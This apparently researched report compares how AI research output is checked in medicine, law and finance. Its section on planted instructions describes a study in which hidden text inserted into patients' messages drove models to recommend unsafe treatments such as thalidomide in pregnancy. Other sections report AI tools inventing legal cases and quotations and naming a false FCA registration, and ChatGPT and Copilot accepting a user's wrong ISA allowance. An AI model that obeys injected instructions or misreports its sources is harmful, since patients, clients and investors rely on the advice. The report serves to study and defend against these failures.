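In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an expert reference work AI systems can reproduce. They asked 17 search models and research agents to write guidelines on 50 kinds of tumour, then compared the results with the World Health Organization's (WHO) classification of tumours. A judge model counted how many of the WHO's claims each system had reproduced and checked whether the page cited for a claim was about the same topic.

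| System | WHO claims reproduced | Claims with a cited page on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-v1.5-pro (agent) | 45.2% | 96.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research (agent) | 44.7% | 85.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini deep research (agent) | 44.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 35.3% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 34.2% | 48.8% |
| Baichuan-M3-Plus with search | 28.3% | 97.1% |

The paper calls the last column "factual consistency", which is misleading because a page can cover the same topic as a claim and still contradict it. Baichuan-M3-Plus scored highest of the 17 systems on this measure but reproduced the second-fewest of the WHO's claims.

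Even the best agent missed at least half of the WHO's references. Its search score was 0.496, with 60% of the weight on finding the WHO's references and 40% on citing enough references of any kind. This means it found between 16% and 50% of the WHO's references, and only 16% if it always cited at least as many references as the WHO did.

Liu and colleagues also warn of a critical gap in treatment guidance, because the systems averaged only 19.2% on treatment claims. That warning seems too strong. The score measures how many of the WHO's claims the systems included, so a low score doesn't mean that they made false claims. None of the benchmark's 20 section types is about treatment, so the systems had little reason to discuss it. The low coverage is still a good reason to compare a report with a guideline.

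It is unclear whether specialised clinical tools are better than general models. *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, by iatroX, a company with its own clinical AI product, describes two 2026 studies with opposite results. In *Nature Medicine*, a team from NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on exam questions, benchmark items and 100 real queries from physicians. In a preprint called Real-POCQi, 149 physicians graded answers to 620 real queries and put OpenEvidence ahead, including on the quality of its sources. Those queries all came from OpenEvidence's own users, who may ask the kinds of question it handles well.

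### Planted instructions in medical advice

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an attack in which a model treats an attacker's text as instructions instead of data. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such attacks could make models recommend unsafe treatments.

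The researchers simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a model, covering 12 situations such as high blood pressure, a severe cough and nausea in pregnancy. In half the conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message in favour of a particular drug or red ginseng, a herbal product. Some instructions used details of the patient's case, and others cited invented studies or guidelines.

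The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with hidden instructions (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without them (3.7%). The recommendation persisted two turns later in 69.4% of the conversations with hidden instructions. The paper also reports a figure of 33 of 36 for the most harmful advice, but this is less certain because the paper lists five such situations, which would give 45 conversations.

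The main test used three small models, including GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then tested larger models on a single case involving a pregnant patient and thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

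These instructions were in the user's own message, where malicious code running in the browser could put them. A planted web page may be less effective. In the Cornell test on supplements, only 10% of reports named the planted compound.

Lee and colleagues argue that the main defence must be to block the injection, because manipulated advice is hard to distinguish from normal advice. Their argument is persuasive for red ginseng, which the models recommended in all 45 conversations where the hidden instructions promoted it. But a doctor who read the label would reject thalidomide for a pregnant patient at once, and a search for an invented study would find nothing. Ordinary source review, if someone does it, therefore protects well against the most dangerous recommendations in the experiment.

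False content can also spread without any instruction. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a later experiment, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, with nine models and more than a million prompts. The researchers inserted one invented recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, into real hospital discharge summaries. The models often repeated the false advice. A doctor who gives an agent a patient's notes with a question should therefore check whether a recommendation came from the notes or from the medical literature.

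### Clinical tools that carry advertising

OpenEvidence is free to verified health professionals and students in the United States and Canada because it sells advertising. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, repeats the company's claim that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily. That seems high, because only 39% of physicians in the American Medical Association's early 2026 survey used any AI for summaries of research and standards of care. Some physicians may use OpenEvidence only for other tasks, such as paperwork, but probably too few to explain such a high daily figure.

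OpenEvidence (2024) states in its advertising policy that its systems for ads and answers are "fully unconnected", that it clearly marks ads and that advertisers cannot influence the answers. This is the company's own account, last updated in August 2024, about a year before it added Deep Consult, which writes longer research reports.

OpenEvidence discloses less about how it produces its answers. Martyniuk and McNeil compared OpenEvidence's Deep Consult with UpToDate, a subscription reference work for clinicians, on one question about cervical screening. UpToDate listed its authors and their disclosures, while OpenEvidence listed neither. Deep Consult cited 13 references in April 2026 and 23 when they repeated the question a month later. UpToDate cited 74. UpToDate costs $579 a year and, according to eMarketer's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*, doesn't offer advertising.

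An ad can influence a doctor even when it is kept separate from the tool's answers. *Are Physicians Easy Prey?* (Ziegelstein, 2026) argues that drug companies fund free clinical tools to influence doctors at the moment of care. Ziegelstein was writing for EBSCO, which sells a competing tool, but the argument is plausible because a doctor using such a tool is often about to choose a treatment.

Drug companies can also try to influence the answers without buying ads. *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug*, from the marketing agency Precision AQ, warns them that a clinical AI tool may build its summary around a competitor's three-year-old study because it hasn't indexed their own. Companies therefore have a reason to make their trials more visible to these tools. Even if advertisers don't control an answer, it can still rest largely on trials they paid for and promoted.

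There seems to be no published independent test of whether advertising affects the answers clinical tools give. A researcher could ask the same questions before and during an advertising campaign and count how often the answers recommend the advertised drug. Because answers vary from run to run, the researcher would need about 1,100 answers in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. New trials or guidelines could also change the answers between the two periods, so the researcher would need to track similar drugs that nobody was advertising.

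A doctor can ask for a comparison table first, as in the flight-booking test. But Maier and colleagues report that this did not succeed with harmful sponsored products, so the doctor still needs to check the label.

### The FDA's draft framework

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft framework for judging how much supporting evidence an AI model needs. The FDA (2025) draft applies when a company uses a model's output to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

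The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question and the "context of use", which is the exact role the model will play in answering it. The company then assesses the model's risk, plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

Risk depends on model influence, which is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. A model needs the strongest evidence when its output alone determines a serious decision, and less when its output only adds to other tests.

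The FDA framework addresses drug sponsors and manufacturers, as the law firm MoFo (2025) explains, so it doesn't cover a doctor's own research. It is also non-binding and was apparently still a draft in October 2026, when IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026) was last updated. Even for drug companies, it excludes drug discovery and operational work such as drafting a submission.

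By analogy, a doctor might still apply its two-part scale to an AI report like this:

| | A mistake would do little harm | A mistake could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The report is one of several sources | Open the cited page | Also read the label and the guideline |
| The decision rests on the report | Open the page and read the guideline | Read the label, the guideline and the trial, and ask a pharmacist or colleague |

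The analogy is imperfect, because the FDA wants evidence about a model before anyone relies on it, whereas source review checks a single report.

### Guidance for systematic reviews

Guidance for systematic reviews, which collect and appraise all the evidence on a question by a stated method, comes closer to source review. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which publish or support such reviews, issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* in November 2025.

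The *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025) makes review authors ultimately responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. Cochrane adds in its announcement that they must report their AI use transparently and ensure that it doesn't compromise the review's rigour. In a copy of the full statement, Flemyng (2025) warns that commercial interests often drive AI development and that tools are often opaque about their limitations.

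Under its draft, the FDA would ask for more evidence as the risk rises, while the position statement holds authors responsible at any level of risk. Neither principle specifies how many of an AI tool's citations an author should open. The ordinary methods of systematic reviews give firmer protection. Cochrane's standards, for example, require at least two people to decide independently which studies to include, so someone reads the sources whether or not a tool has summarised them.

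A doctor looking up one treatment has no second reader and mostly decides for herself how to check the answer. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study from 2026, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described relying on their own knowledge, gut feeling, rereading and follow-up questions. Some also looked at how reliable the cited sources were, which gave them a sense of security. A doctor using most of these methods would probably have missed the error in the branded-drug example, because 60 mg is the normal dose and the source is a respected journal.

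## Law: the duty to read every authority cited

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of," the authorities (statutes, rules and earlier court decisions) they rely on.

### Four checks, in order

For each case that a report cites, a lawyer has to confirm four things:

1. The case exists. She looks up the name and the citation, which gives the volume and page where the decision appears, and confirms that both lead to the same case.
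2. The quotation is in it. She searches the decision for the quoted words and confirms the page number.
3. The holding supports the proposition. The holding is what the court decided, and she has to read the decision to find it.
4. The case is still good law. She uses a citator, a database that lists later decisions citing the case, to see whether a higher court has reversed or narrowed it. She also checks whether the legislature has changed the statute the court applied.

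The first two checks are lookups and usually take a few minutes. The third takes longer because it requires reading the decision, not just searching it for words. Suppose the appeal decision cited in the litigator's report is real and contains the quoted sentence, which says that a late notice doesn't defeat a claim unless the delay caused harm. When she reads the decision, she finds that the judges were only summarising the losing side's argument in that sentence.

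The fourth check can take the longest, because a decision's text doesn't show how later courts treated it. Suppose she finds a second case that does favour her client. The citator lists 80 later decisions, and after reading several of them she learns that the state's highest court has limited the rule to insurance contracts.

An AI's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right about the law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. They answered confidently and well on established contract principles but were often confidently wrong about recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%.

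*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI can do the checking. The researchers took 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeal briefs, inserted errors into many of them and had five models look for the errors. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of them. The best system detected nonexistent cases reliably, but GPT-5 found only 83.2% of misstated holdings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would spend much of her time on false alarms. The benchmark has no category for cases that a later court overruled, so it doesn't test the fourth check.

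### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

In June 2025, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, a defendant in a New York trademark case, filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Failla's *Opinion and Order* of 5 February 2026 sets out the lawyer's explanation.

He found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with some AI features. He then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, one by a citation checker called Paxton AI. He never checked the citations himself. A bar association library offered free use of Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases, but he said he hadn't had time to go. He suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors. The judge didn't believe this and found that he had used AI to generate the citations and failed to verify them.

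If his account of the three reviews is true, they caught very few of the invented cases. If each had removed 70% of those left, the rate assumed in earlier examples, the first draft would have had to contain more than 500 for 14 to remain. Looking up each case once in a database of decisions would have exposed them all.

Another defendant's lawyer noticed the errors and reported them. Affable's lawyer then filed a response that misquoted a real decision, and then a proposed brief that cited one more nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The volume and page he gave for it belong to an appeal in a criminal case, which shows why a reviewer should look up the volume and page as well as the case name.

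The judge struck Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. She wrote that she did not oppose using AI for legal research. According to the National Law Review (2026), she also held that the lawyer would have broken the rules even if his explanation were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them.

On 9 October 2026, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had uncovered the fake citations. That lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, but the judge cut the fees by 10%, mainly because the offender worked alone and had limited means. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, these figures imply 73.2 hours of work, including time on the fee request, while checking that 60 cases exist would have taken a few hours at most.

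### One admitted error among 58 citations

An Illinois case shows why confirming that the cases exist isn't enough. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes a post-trial brief in which lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority cited 58 cases, including one that their opponents could not find. The lawyers' firm apologised and blamed a single partner, who had used ChatGPT. Lead counsel argued that the missing case was just one citation among 58.

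The opponents then read the other cases and identified 14 places where a cited case did not support the claim. The court said these were nonexistent quotes and fabricated holdings, not differences of interpretation. The opponents also found AI errors in two earlier filings. In December 2025, the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and an individual lawyer to pay $10,000. It considered the lawyers' later misrepresentation of the extent of the problem more serious than the original errors.

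The firm had about 440 lawyers, and its policy required meticulous review of AI output. Some of its lawyers had published articles on the dangers of unverified AI. The partner who wrote the text knew that other partners would review it, and lead counsel didn't consider reading the cases part of his final review. Several people reviewed the brief, but nobody took responsibility for the citations. A firm can avoid this by recording who read each case.

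### When the other side misses the error

Opposing counsel may not catch an invented case, even though they have every reason to look for one. In *Dec v. Mullin*, which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided in March 2026, one side's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation, and opposing counsel didn't notice. The lawyer denied using AI and later said he had copied the passage from another brief, which nobody could locate.

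The court admonished him but imposed no further penalty, because the error was unintentional, he was contrite and the passage stated an undisputed legal standard. It added that opposing counsel's failure "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". According to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), the court did not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's citations.

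The lack of dispute over the point may also explain why the other side missed the errors, since lawyers have little reason to look up cases for a rule they accept. Sometimes neither side checks, as in a 2026 Mississippi case where a federal judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides for AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases.

### What Charlotin's database can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of such cases. In June 2026 it had 1,600 entries from 35 countries, of which 1,116 came from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October. (Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a paper dated July, gives a figure of more than 2,293, which is hard to reconcile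 with a lower total in October.)

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Members of the public can suggest cases. An entry doesn't always mean a sanction, since some courts only gave a warning. Most US entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 such entries and 587 that involved lawyers.

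The database can't be used to calculate an error rate for AI-assisted filings, because nobody knows how many there are or how many contain errors. The database includes only errors that someone noticed, a court discussed and Charlotin found.

For the same reason, its growth doesn't show that AI tools are getting worse. US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Over about the same period, according to research that Williams cites, the share of sampled federal complaints containing text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% to 18%. Greater use of AI could explain part of the growth, and closer attention from judges and opponents could explain more.

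The database doesn't support the the comparison between specialised legal tools and general chatbots, although The Straits Times reports that the data suggest the specialised tools are more reliable. It doesn't show how many lawyers use each kind of tool, and the tool is unknown in most of the US entries involving lawyers.

Invented cases are the most common error in the database, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to an analysis described by Social Science Space. This ranking may partly reflect which errors are easiest to prove. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* describes one example. The judge in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* counted only fabricated citations and left out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations "grossly misleading".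 Misstated holdings may therefore be much more common than the database suggests.

### Tests of legal research tools

The best-known test of AI tools made for lawyers is now mainly of historical interest. Stanford researchers found that leading products gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The journal article appeared in 2025, but the American Bar Association (ABA) cited these figures in July 2024, so the tested products are more than two years old. The figures cover every kind of wrong answer, not just invented cases.

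A newer test directly measures how often AI invents cases, but only in general-purpose chatbots. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name and number did not match. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

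Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. If 6.57% of citations are hallucinated and the errors are independent, a document with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI has since released later models, and the rate for a research agent that searches a legal database could be quite different.

There seems to be no comparably recent independent test of the main commercial legal products. Williams, who works for the New York courts, reports that the state bar association has acknowledged the lack of independent studies and benchmarks. One case does show that these products haven't eliminated the problem. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), which the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites as an example, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that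 the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

### The courts' rule and ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) sounds more flexible than the rule in *Park v. Kim*. It states that the right amount of checking depends on the AI tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less if the tool is designed for legal work and her experience with it gives her good reason to rely on it.

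For most legal work, the courts' rule and the ABA's opinion don't conflict. The rule covers authorities cited in court filings, while the opinion also covers tasks such as generating ideas or summarising contracts. They could conflict when a lawyer uses a familiar research tool to find cases for a brief. If she took the opinion to mean that she could cite those cases unread, she would break the courts' rule. The opinion is ethical advice and can't excuse her, so the safe reading is that lawyers may vary how much they check only above the minimum that courts require.

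The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that the ABA's advice is wrong for legal research. Vendors keep changing their tools, so last month's good results may not hold today, and the ABA itself calls AI "a rapidly moving target". This is a strong objection to relying on past experience with a tool. But the article ends by recommending that lawyers verify AI output "according to risk", which is close to the ABA's general principle.

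The article also criticises the ABA's example of a lawyer who tests a tool on some contracts and then relies on its summaries of the rest. The size of the test matters, because a tool that summarised 30 contracts accurately could still have an error rate of almost 10%.

Williams points out that lawyers can't adjust their checking to the tool and task without knowing how often the tool fails at that task. Evidence on failure rates mostly doesn't exist, but a lawyer can follow a rule to read every cited authority without knowing any error rate.

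However, such a rule doesn't deal with omissions. Williams describes a New York judge's complaint that AI-written filings often omit binding appeals court decisions. A citator helps only partly, because it finds only decisions that cite the cases the lawyer already has.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, points out that AI models can't distinguish true statements from false ones and that users can't see how the models reach their answers. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, so they have to check everything a model produces. Yuvaraj argues that as AI saves more time, the need for manual checking grows correspondingly, so the net value is often negligible. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and explains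 that when people trust AI more, its mistakes do more harm to clients.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes. It also points out that lawyers already have to verify the work of junior colleagues, that people make mistakes too, and that general chatbots are the wrong tools for legal research. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of human mistakes, as their checker found several citation errors in briefs from before AI chatbots.

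A practising lawyer answered in the comments that an invented case creates extra work, because a lawyer can search for it for a long time without being sure it doesn't exist. He added that many lawyers use general chatbots, whether or not they should, and that checking must also cover what the AI omitted.

The disagreement is partly about which work to count. A lawyer has to read every case she cites, however she found it, so using AI adds only the work of ruling out invented cases and looking for missing ones.

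Suppose a brief needs 20 cases, which take 8 hours to find by hand and 10 to read, or 18 hours in total. An AI report supplies all 20 within minutes, along with five invented cases that take 15 minutes each to rule out. Reading the real cases and ruling out the invented ones takes 11.25 hours, so the AI saves time only if the lawyer can search for omitted cases in less than 6.75 hours. If she has to repeat the whole 8-hour search, she loses 1.25 hours. These numbers are made up, but they show that whether the AI saves time depends mainly on how thorough the search for omitted cases has to be.

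Yuvaraj's argument is therefore plausible for difficult research, but he doesn't show that the effort of checking must rise in step with the time saved. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) generally supports his view but limits it similarly, by distinguishing low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to check, from core legal work, which takes a lot.

### Promotional sources in legal research

All these court cases concern authority that the AI invented or misstated, not pages planted to influence legal research. No published study seems to measure how often promotional pages shape AI legal reports. Microsoft found legal services among the companies trying to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories, but it didn't show that any lawyer's research changed as a result.

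The closest example comes from *Flycatcher*. In his response to the court, Affable's lawyer quoted a sentence as coming from *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 decision on invented cases, but the sentence wasn't in the decision. The judge searched for it on Google and found it on the website of the law firm Goldberg Segalla, in an article about one of its lawyers' analysis of the case. She concluded that AI had produced the false quotation.

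Law firms publish such articles partly to attract clients, so marketing material was mistaken for law here. The article discussed a real decision, though, and nothing suggests that the firm wanted anyone to quote it as the court's words. The second of the four checks would also have caught the mistake, since a search of *Mata* for the sentence would have found nothing.

Lawyers must cite the law itself, which gives them some protection that doctors and investors lack. A firm that publishes a favourable article about a rule can't change the text of a court's decision. A biased article could still influence which cases an agent looks for. A firm that usually defends insurers might discuss only the decisions that insurers won. If an agent relied on that article, its report could cite real cases that pass all four checks and still omit the best cases for a policyholder.

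## Finance: filings, conflicts of interest and paid promotion

An investment recommendation can be harmful even if every figure in it is accurate, because the person promoting an asset often makes money when others buy it. In a "pump and dump", fraudsters buy a cheap, little-traded share, praise it until the price rises, then sell to the people who believed them. The fraud is old but still common enough that FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, highlights fraud in small companies' shares in its 2026 oversight report.

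Financial facts also go out of date faster than a drug label or a court decision. A savings rate can change within days and a share price within seconds.

Readers who act on the same recommendation can also move the price. Many small tokens trade against a pool of dollars and tokens. The price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens, and each trade keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, so the price is $0.10. If ten people read similar AI reports and each spend $10,000 on the token, the pool will hold $200,000 and 500,000 tokens, and the price will be $0.40.

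If a promoter now sells 500,000 tokens of his own, he receives $100,000 and the price falls back to $0.10. When the readers, to whom the fourfold rise looked like proof of good advice, sell too, they get back only about $33,000 of their $100,000, ignoring fees. The damage from a bad recommendation therefore depends partly on how many other people received it, which a reader can't tell from one report.

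### Checking the little-known token

Suppose the report recommends the payments token because it costs $0.10 and the project's total value is only ten times its annual fee income of $500,000. The report also names a listed bank as a partner. The investor can check these claims in four steps.

He first tries to trace each figure to a filing and notes its date. A listed company's revenue would appear in its reports to the regulator, but this project files none. The fee figure comes from the project's own website and is nine months old. The public record of transactions shows that fees have since fallen to $100,000 a year. The bank's latest annual report doesn't mention the project. Banks needn't list every small partner, so this doesn't prove the partnership is false, but the project is still the only source for it.

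He then recomputes the ratio to include the 450 million tokens the founders hold. The report counted only the 50 million in circulation, which are worth $5 million. With all 500 million included, the project is worth $50 million at the current price, or 500 times its current fees.

Next, he searches regulators' registers, including FINRA's BrokerCheck in the United States and the FCA's Financial Services Register in the UK, for the issuer and the newsletter the report cites. Neither name appears. Rules on tokens differ between countries, so their absence doesn't prove fraud, but he would probably have little protection if something went wrong.

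Finally, he asks who profits if he buys. The founders can start selling their tokens next month, and according to the newsletter's small print, the project paid the author in tokens. US law requires people paid to promote a security to disclose the payment, but a token might not legally count as a security.

He decides not to buy. The token could still rise in price, but the report gives him no good reason to expect it.

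### Correct numbers with the wrong meaning

Finding a number in a filing isn't enough to confirm it. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, gave three current models 540 questions about 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right company, item, period, unit and scope. These are some of the errors they found:

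| What the agent got wrong | Number it gave | Correct number |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: one firm's shares in a games company, given as the whole Point72 group's holding | 256 | 2,854,645 |
| Item: ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year, given as all its current debt | $4,892 million | $4,955 million |
| Period: a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report, given as the year-end figure | $7,832 million | $9,227 million |
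| Unit: a column in dollars, read as thousands of dollars | $0.54 million | $542 |

Errors of this kind made up 67.5% to 81.8% of each agent's failing claims. They include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. When the question asked for the total holding of a group of investment firms, about 91% of the numbers matched their source, but fewer than half had the right meaning. A reviewer who only searched the filing for the number would have wrongly accepted more than half of these claims.

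The agents may do better in ordinary use. In the test, they had no web access and could search the documents only by keyword, with up to six queries per question. In a separate trial, six such queries found all the necessary passages for only 57% of questions. Zhu and colleagues also chose kinds of filing that are easy to misread. For example, large investors reported their holdings in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since then, so a comparison across that date can be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

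Statements based on several numbers also need checking. *Fin-RATE* (2026), another benchmark on SEC filings, has separate error categories for invented comparisons and invented trends. If a report claims that a company's profit margin is improving, the reviewer should calculate the margin for each year.

### Research agents and professional analysts

Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, compared four research agents with professional analysts. They chose 25 large US companies and collected 100 analyst reports from two firms, written before the companies' quarterly results in 2025. The agents wrote reports on the same companies at about the same dates. These are the results for one of the firms:

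| Author | Quality (1 to 4) | Error in financial forecasts | Average overestimate of share price after 3 months | Buy and sell advice in the right direction after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 2.84 | 17.1% | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 23.1% | 17.0% | 61.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 27.6% | 19.7% | 71.8% |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 21.5% | 10.0% | 76.9% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 17.5% | 33.6% | 61.8% |

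All four agents gave better buy and sell advice than the analysts over six months, so Haque and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, are too sweeping when they conclude that AI reports fall short in quality, forecasting and verifiability. But the measure of that advice is weak, because it leaves out "hold" recommendations, and an agent that recommended buying everything would score well whenever most shares rose. The agents also ran on 2025 models, and GPT-5 judged the quality of the reports.

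Every author's price targets were too high on average. Grok's were the most optimistic, and it was the only agent listed as having real-time data from Twitter, where anyone can promote a share. With only four agents, the study can't show whether Grok's optimism is connected to its Twitter data.

The benchmark scores citations by having a model compare each claim with the page cited for it. This tests whether the page supports the claim, but not whether the page is reliable. *FinDeepResearch* (2025) criticises earlier financial benchmarks for mostly grading short answers or giving a whole report one rough score. Its own test covers 64 companies in eight markets and has 15,808 grading items, according to *FinNextAssist* (2026). The items cover recognition, calculation, abstraction and interpretation, so they don't grade the ability to judge a source's motives.

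### Tests by a consumer group

The UK consumer group Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and travel to six AI tools in September 2025, and its experts marked the answers. One question asked how to invest the annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, but deliberately gave the allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the error, and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. A reviewer should therefore check the facts in the question as well as those in the answer.

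In 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions on personal finance. Marks for accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These are average marks, so 58% doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests with search switched on gave different results. Google's objection is fair about the ranking, since Perplexity came top in 2025 and joint last in 2026. But a small test is enough to show that a particular error can happen. Neither test scored sources separately, although the experts commented on some of them.

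### Confirmed cases and warnings

In several confirmed cases from these tests, AI tools directed people to promotional or unsuitable sources. In 2026, Google's AI Overviews responded to an investing question with a link to a YouTube video promoting shares, and ChatGPT invented a savings product. Copilot showed a paid link to a company that buys homes quickly for cash, often for less than the market price. In 2025, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed companies notorious for charging high fees for tax refunds alongside the free government service.

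Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* reports that Claude, when asked for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency, wrongly said that the exchange Binance was registered with the FCA. The regulator had ordered Binance in 2021 to stop regulated activities in the UK. An investor could have found the error by checking the FCA's register.

Nothing suggests that anyone planted material to cause these answers. The evidence on planting is indirect. The Cornell researchers got an invented coin into some reports, but only in an experiment. Microsoft found a financial blog trying to influence assistants' memories but did not measure whether it worked. FINRA's warning about small companies' shares concerns fraud in general. No published case seems to show that someone used AI answers to raise the price of a real asset. Such a case would be hard to prove, because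 trading records show who bought an asset but not what they had read.

### What regulators require

Financial firms can't blame an AI tool for bad advice. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokerages to have a supervision system reasonably designed to comply with the law, whatever tools they use. FINRA's 2026 oversight report adds no new rules, according to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity*. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA reminds firms of their existing duties when they use generative AI and discusses the risks of AI agents for the first time. FINRA also suggests that firms test their tools for accuracy and monitor them through output logs, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

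In its 2019 interpretation of investment advisers' duty to clients, the SEC comes closer to requiring source review. It expects advisers to investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. In the UK, the FCA requires the firms it authorises to communicate in a way that is fair, clear and not misleading. People who ask a chatbot directly have less protection. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, discussed whether consumers could get compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice, but Which? notes that they can't yet.

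US banking regulators explicitly adjust checks to risk, but not for this kind of AI. On 17 April 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a faulty or misused model. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), banks should fit their controls to their size, complexity and model risk, but regulators won't criticise them for not following the guidance.

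The regulators' model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The consultancy Protiviti reports that the regulators have promised to ask for information on AI models, so the exclusion may change.

None of these regulators seems to tie the amount of checking to the sum invested or the number of people who receive a recommendation, but a firm can do this itself. In the earlier worked example, each tenfold increase in damage justified about two more checks. By the same reasoning, a recommendation sent to 10,000 clients instead of one justifies about eight extra checks, and possibly more if the clients' purchases could move the price.

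### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on an IT system that enforces welfare rules. The department was paying about A$440,000 for recommendations from a firm that also audits companies' accounts, though the report wasn't investment advice.

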